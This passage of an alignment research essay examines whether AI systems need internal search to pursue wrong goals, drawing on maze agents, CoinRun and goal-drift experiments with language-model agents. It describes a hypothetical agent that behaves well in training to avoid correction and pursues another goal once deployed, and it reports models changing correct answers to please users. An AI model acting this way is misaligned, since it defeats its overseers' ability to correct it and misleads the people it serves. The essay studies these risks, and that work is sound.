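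Whether this is internal search depends on what counts as the system. If the system is the network alone, the search may be almost entirely outside it. To write that the second train is cheapest, the network only has to pick the smaller of two numbers already in the text. If the system is the network together with its notes, it compares candidates by an explicit rule, as the 2019 definition requires.

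This question came up with chess engines long before it did with language models. Whether Leela searches depends on whether we mean the engine or the network inside it. In a tournament run by Ruoss and colleagues, Leela's network was rated about 2290 when it chose moves directly, and the engine was rated 2858 when it could search by running 400 simulations before each move. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) uses a different rating scale and gives April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, both of which search.

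Written reasoning also lets a network do more sequential computation than its fixed number of layers allows. The Sokoban agent does something similar by pausing before it acts, and its plans change faster during these pauses.

The boundary can also move during training. Leela's network learns by imitating the results of searches that an earlier version guided, so it learns to give answers in one step that once took many. Sandmann and colleagues see a parallel in reasoning models, where a language model guides a search through possible chains of thought and the network is then trained on the chains that led to correct answers. A later model may give the same answer without writing out a comparison of the options. Someone who examined only its text might conclude that it had stopped searching, but it might instead have learned the answers or be doing some of the search internally.

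Which boundary to use depends on the purpose. To predict what an agent will do at work, it makes sense to include whatever it always has with it, such as its notes and tools. To find out what would remain if its developer switched off the written reasoning or used the network in another product, one has to study the network alone. An agent might plan well with its notes, tools and written reasoning but hardly at all without them.

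Even on the wider view, a written comparison counts only if it affects the choice. The agent might have settled on a train before it wrote anything and then listed three for show. Researchers can test this by editing the agent's notes and seeing whether its choice changes, much as Bush and colleagues edited the Sokoban plans. If they swap the two prices and the agent books the other train, the comparison affected the choice. Otherwise, something else determined it. The test is worth running because Leela's network often works out the right move and plays another. Sandmann and colleagues cite similar results for language models, in which later layers replaced a correct answer with one that matched false examples in the prompt or what the user seemed to want.

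Tools complicate matters further. An agent that passes the request to a route planner states the objective and acts on the answer, but leaves all the comparing of routes to a program that somebody else wrote. Changing "cheapest" to "fastest" in the request is enough to retarget the agent. By the 2019 definition, the route planner is the optimizer and the network may not be one, although the network sets the planner's objective.

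## Can a goal carry over to new situations without search?

A wrong goal does the most damage when a system keeps pursuing it competently in untested conditions. People who define goals by internal search expect this mainly from systems that search, because such systems can work out a new way to reach their objective when their surroundings change. They expect a collection of learned rules to stop working instead. If they are mistaken, checking networks only for signs of search will miss some of the dangerous ones.

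### The green-arrow maze

On AXRP, Hubinger used a maze to explain the problem. In his example, an agent trains on small mazes and earns a reward for reaching the end, where there is always a green arrow. It then faces larger mazes where the arrow is at a random place in the middle. The agent might get lost, which would mean that its ability had failed to carry over. If it can still find its way around, it might go to the end, as intended, or to the arrow. An observer can't tell which from its behaviour in training, because the arrow was always at the end. The observer also can't tell whether the agent plans its routes or follows rules of thumb, a difference that Hubinger expects to matter in new mazes.

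Filan asked why developers can't train an agent in the conditions where they will use it. Hubinger replied that conditions always change, if only because time passes. Even an agent that never stops learning has to act in each new situation before anyone can correct it. Shah and colleagues describe an example in *Goal Misgeneralization*. Their agent earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were left. As the agent got better at chopping, it usually cleared the whole area, and it earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some trees standing. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the agent drove the trees extinct and could never recover.

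Hubinger worries most about a planning agent that wants the arrow and realises that it is in training. It might go to the end of every maze during training, so that its goal isn't changed, and then head for arrows once it is in use. In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, Demski argues that even this behaviour might not require search. A system that stores its goal separately from its knowledge of the world could combine the two by direct calculation and conclude that it should cooperate for now.

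### Rules that pursue the wrong target

Around the start of 2020, Matthew Barnett argued that a system could competently pursue the wrong thing without searching. He imagined a lunar lander that must land between two flags. In training, the ground between the flags is always red, and the lander learns three rules. If the red ground is to its left, it runs its left thruster at 45 per cent and its right thruster at 50. If the red ground is to its right, it does the reverse, and if the red ground is directly below, it runs both at 35. At a site with a red crater and a blue landing pad, the lander will steer competently into the crater.

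It is just as accurate to say that the lander's goal is to reach red ground as to say that it has the pad's location wrong. Barnett pointed out that it locates the red ground correctly, so better information about the site wouldn't correct its behavior.

Barnett's other example is a small network that earns reward for opening chests, which requires keys. Heading for the nearest key is a good way to earn reward where keys are scarce. The network could do this with a simple rule: move towards a key if one is in sight, and otherwise follow the wall. Where keys are plentiful, the same rule would lead it to keep collecting them long after it had enough.

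Hubinger replied that the lander could count as an optimizer whose objective depends on its situation. He also thought a system would need optimisation to have abilities robust enough to pose a serious risk, though he was "pretty uncertain" about this. Barnett doubted that the word "objective" helps here. Suppose someone follows the instruction to become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails. They could be described as maximising something, but the instruction is a better description.

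To show that rules could be more powerful, Barnett imagined an agent whose rules call complicated routines, such as one that finds the fastest route to Paris. A reader objected that finding the fastest route involves search. Barnett answered that the error lies in the rules that decide when to use the routine, not in the search. He is right about the error, but his example no longer shows that a system can be highly competent without search.

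A wall-following rule is a better example, because it can solve mazes far larger than those the agent trained on. In a maze without loops, an agent that keeps one hand on the wall eventually goes down every passage. A loop-free maze of 25 by 25 squares has 624 openings between squares, and the agent goes through each at most twice. If it stops when it sees a green arrow, it will find the arrow within 1,248 moves, wherever the arrow is. This agent compares no routes, yet it carries the wrong goal over to larger mazes. A planner with a map would reach the arrow faster. If the maze has loops, the arrow may be beside a wall that the agent never touches. The agent will then repeat the same circuit without finding the arrow, while the planner can still find a route to it.

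A goal can carry over without search as long as the rule for reaching it still works in the new conditions. The lander's rules work wherever there is open sky between it and the red ground, but they would fail if it had to fly away from the red ground first to get around a cliff.

### Errors that share a direction

A more general reply to Barnett is Demski's point that there is no particular reason to expect a system's errors to favour the same outcome unless the system has compressed its rules into a goal. A system whose errors favour different outcomes will tend to be unreliable, but it won't steer the world toward any one of them.

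The lander does no search, but its errors share a direction because all three of its rules depend on the position of the red ground. If it had instead learned a high-altitude rule that depended on colour and a low-altitude rule that depended on the flags, it would fly towards the crater and then, with no flags below it, might drift away again. Whether the errors share a direction therefore depends on whether the rules use the same signal. A shared signal might count as a represented target, which would fit Demski's suggestion that representation matters more than search.

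Demski claims that equally effective systems are "equally concerning", whether or not they search. This is hard to deny if "equally effective" covers every situation the systems will meet. But search theorists claim that a system without search will be less effective in new situations, so the argument assumes that they are wrong. If "equally effective" covers only training, the conclusion doesn't follow. The wall-follower and the planner might both solve every small maze, but only the planner can reliably reach an arrow in a maze with loops. The argument is still useful after a system has performed well in new conditions, because learning that it doesn't search is then no reason to worry less.

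Another reader of Barnett's posts gave a good reason to care about search even in a system that rarely uses it. In the reader's example, a prison has five layers of security, each of which works nine times out of ten. A prisoner who would walk through an open door but never plans to escape has a one in 100,000 chance of getting past all five. A second prisoner lives much the same way but spends an hour a day planning a breakout. He can look for a way to make all five layers fail at once, so multiplying their failure rates no longer gives his chance of escape. Rules that work well against each layer separately might never produce such a plan.

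These arguments led some people to separate the worry that AI systems will pursue wrong goals from the theory that they work by search. Shah thought it very unlikely that most powerful AI systems would be optimizers in the 2019 sense, but still expected them to pursue wrong goals in new situations. One person who helped write the 2019 definition was happy to give up the claim that agents are well described as optimizers, but wanted to keep the claim that an agent's goals can differ from the reward used to train it.

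### Agents that learned the wrong goal

*Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when a system keeps its abilities in new conditions but pursues a different goal from the one its designers intended. The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents that earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it in random places, the agents generally ignored it and went to the right-hand end. Placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels made this much less common.

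They also trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, which left open whether colour or shape mattered. When they made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials.

Their third experiment tested Barnett's idea about keys. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, and in the test the ratio was reversed. The agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though it could use only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying.

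All these agents were feedforward networks, which pass information through a fixed series of layers and keep no memory between moves. Langosco and colleagues say that goal misgeneralisation can occur without a learned search process, but they did not check whether their agents had one. The closest check is by Turner's group, who found no evidence that a maze network from the same study compared routes. So simple networks can probably carry a wrong goal into new levels without search, but these experiments don't prove it.

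CoinRun also provides evidence that two parts of an agent trained on the same reward can make different errors. Each agent had an *actor* that chose the moves and a *critic* that estimated future reward and guided the actor's training. The critic gave the highest values to positions beside the wall at the end of the level, and seeing the coin made no noticeable difference to its estimates. This suggests that the critic had learned to value the wall, while the actor had learned to go right, because when the researchers let the agent pass through the wall, the actor kept moving right all 114 times it got there, even though the critic's estimates were higher at the wall.

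Goals of this kind fit the definition in *Goal Misgeneralization*, which refers only to behaviour. A model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if one can view it as performing the corresponding task well, whether or not the model represents the goal. The model misgeneralises if it could achieve the intended goal in the new setting but behaves consistently with some other goal. To show that it could achieve the intended goal, researchers need to be able to teach it the intended task much faster than they could teach an untrained model.

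Shah and colleagues apply this to an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. In training, the agent learned to follow an expert partner. When the researchers substituted a partner that always visited them in the wrong order, the agent kept following it around the obstacles, even though it could observe that it was losing points. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which doesn't count as pursuing a goal. Following a partner seems to require only the kind of correction a torpedo makes as it follows a ship, so this is a plausible case of goal misgeneralisation without search.

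Shah and colleagues' definition is more doubtful when applied to the language model Gopher. They showed it ten examples in which it had to ask for two unknown numbers before adding them. Given "6 + 2", it asked what 6 was and then correctly answered 8. They describe its goal as asking at least one question before answering. Calling this a habit is at least as natural, since the model only had to copy the form of the examples.

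Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove results about this problem that don't depend on how an agent works inside. Suppose an agent can earn at most 1 point per maze, and training stops once its average is within 0.01 of the best possible. If the cheese is away from the corner in only one maze in 100, an agent that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so training may end with that agent. This holds whether the agent plans a route to the corner or has learned to move up and right.

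The proposed remedy is to keep training on whichever mazes leave the agent furthest below the best possible score. An agent that always runs to the corner will then keep getting mazes with the cheese somewhere else. The proof that this works assumes ideal training. In practice, the available methods led to fewer wrong goals but didn't always prevent them.

### Language models that lose their goal

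People usually give language-model agents a goal in words, so researchers can test whether the agent keeps to it as conditions change. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, allow for differences in ability by measuring how fully a model uses the abilities it has:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

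They estimate the middle term of this formula, the result the model would get if it fully used its abilities, from how well it does each part of the task separately. Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of five blocks. Choosing at random gives 15 centimetres on average, and choosing as well as the model's measuring skill allows would give 17. If the model's towers average 16, it scores one half.

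In one task, a language model measures blocks, and because the measurements are noisy, it should measure each block several times. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each block, but moved on after taking one. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness on some tasks, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. The models ranked in much the same order across tasks, which suggests that a model's persistence carries over from one task to another.

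Such a model may know what to do but not do it. An agent may also start to pursue a different goal, which Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) call *goal drift* in *Technical Report*. Their agents managed investments with a goal such as reducing the emissions of the companies they invested in. Some received news and emails with arguments for pursuing profit instead. Others had instructions to pursue profit temporarily and then return to reducing emissions.

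After 16 rounds of the temporary goal, GPT-4o mini drifted substantially. An agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly drifted after 64 rounds, or more than 90,000 tokens (words or parts of words). To find out why agents drifted, Arike and colleagues replaced the agents' earlier messages with random text. Models that had drifted more in the main experiment also tended to do worse on this test, as one would expect if they drift by copying patterns from earlier in the conversation. Most of these correlations were not statistically significant, so the evidence is only suggestive.

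Copying can also make an agent look more faithful to its goal than it is. Arike and colleagues note that an agent under pressure can keep pursuing its goal by repeating its first few decisions. To return to its original goal after a temporary one, it has to change its behaviour. Tests that require such a change therefore reveal more about an agent's goal than long tests that don't.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the work with newer models, which their developers have since replaced, and tested GPT-4o mini again. All the models except GPT-4o mini kept almost perfectly to their goal under pressure for 30 rounds. But when the newer models took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, several continued in the wrong direction. Their errors were consistent even though nobody had trained them to pursue the wrong goal. They took their direction from the transcript,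 as the lander did from the red ground.

Some models could be tested with and without extended reasoning, which is the closest these experiments come to comparing systems that search with systems that don't. In one test, the researchers changed the instructions halfway through from maximising profit to reducing emissions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched with extended reasoning but consistently failed to without it. Gemini 2.5 Flash switched reliably either way. In a harder test, models took over from GPT-4o mini after it should have returned to maximising profit. Most put new money into profitable companies but failed to sell the shares they already held, and extended reasoning did not reliably prevent this.

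A model can reason at length without comparing options, so these results provide little evidence about search. But they show that reasoning can help an agent abandon a wrong goal when the right one is in its instructions. A model that had learned a wrong goal in training might use the same reasoning ability to pursue that goal more effectively.

Researchers also have to distinguish wrong goals from mistakes about the situation. Arghal and colleagues found that reflecting or rotating a maze did not significantly change how well their language model reached the goal square. On average, 58 per cent of the model's wrong moves would have been right on the map they decoded from its internal activity, so many of its failures were probably mistakes about the maze. In mazes with two equally short routes, one of which passed a useless key, the model picked up the key 67 per cent of the time.

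### What behaviour can't predict

Even complete records of past behaviour allow only limited predictions. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. Suppose two patients in every five have good blood pressure. Treatment A helps one of these two, and treatment B helps both. Each treatment also helps one of the other three.

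A hospital now gives everyone a second drug that guarantees good blood pressure. The records don't show how well A or B works for the three patients whose blood pressure used to be poor. A might help one to four of the five patients, and B might help two to five. An AI that has learned everything in the records could therefore prefer either one, depending on what it assumes about those three.

Bellot and colleagues assume that the AI chooses whatever is best according to its model of the world, but their results don't depend on how it makes those choices. They also prove that if the AI knows something relevant has changed, but nothing specifies how, an observer can't rule out any action. Records from several environments narrow the possibilities.

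The range is wider if the AI may be pursuing a proxy. In the example, B's advantage over A could be as low as −0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. If the AI pursues its own measure of health, and that measure matches the official one in at least 90 per cent of cases where the official one rates a patient as healthy, the lower limit falls to −0.64. If nothing is known about how the two measures are related, the records don't narrow the range.

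These limits apply to predictions based only on behaviour. Anyone who could read the lander's three rules would know it was going to land in the crater. So looking inside a system can be useful even if it turns out not to search.

### A test of matched networks

None of these experiments compares a network that searches with an equally capable one that doesn't. Researchers could do this with the green-arrow maze by training many networks on small mazes with the arrow at the end, then choosing pairs that solve these mazes equally well but by different methods. To confirm that only one network in each pair searches, they could edit the routes it represents, as Bush and colleagues did with their Sokoban agent. They would then test both networks on the same larger mazes, some with loops.

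Some of these mazes should still have the arrow at the end, so that a network can succeed whichever goal it has learned. These mazes would show how well its ability carries over. The rest should have the arrow somewhere else, to show which target the network pursues and how consistently.

| Result in the new mazes | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Only the searching network reliably reaches the arrow | Search is needed to carry this wrong goal over |
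| Both networks reliably reach the arrow | Search is not needed, at least in mazes like these |
| The other network finds its way but alternates between targets | Ability carries over without search, but a consistent goal may not |
| Both networks go to the end | Neither has learned the wrong goal, so the test has to be repeated with a more tempting one |

Sokoban agents of this design that trained on levels with four boxes can also solve levels with more, and Bush and colleagues found that theirs formed similar plans for five and six boxes. This suggests that search can carry ability over to new levels. It doesn't show what happens to a wrong goal, because pushing boxes onto targets was still the right goal in the new levels.

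Search might sometimes keep an agent from pursuing a wrong goal. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses agents that plan by proposing targets and evaluating them. If the evaluation is good enough, such an agent can reject a bad target before acting on it.

Well-matched pairs will be hard to find, because networks that score equally well in small mazes may still differ in ability. Researchers could instead use one network in two ways. For example, they could let a CoinRun actor choose its moves as usual, and then have a program try each move in a copy of the game and pick the one whose result the critic rates highest. Judging by the earlier experiment, the actor would run through the open wall, while the program would tend to stop beside it. Both would miss the coin, but adding search would change which wrong goal the system pursued.
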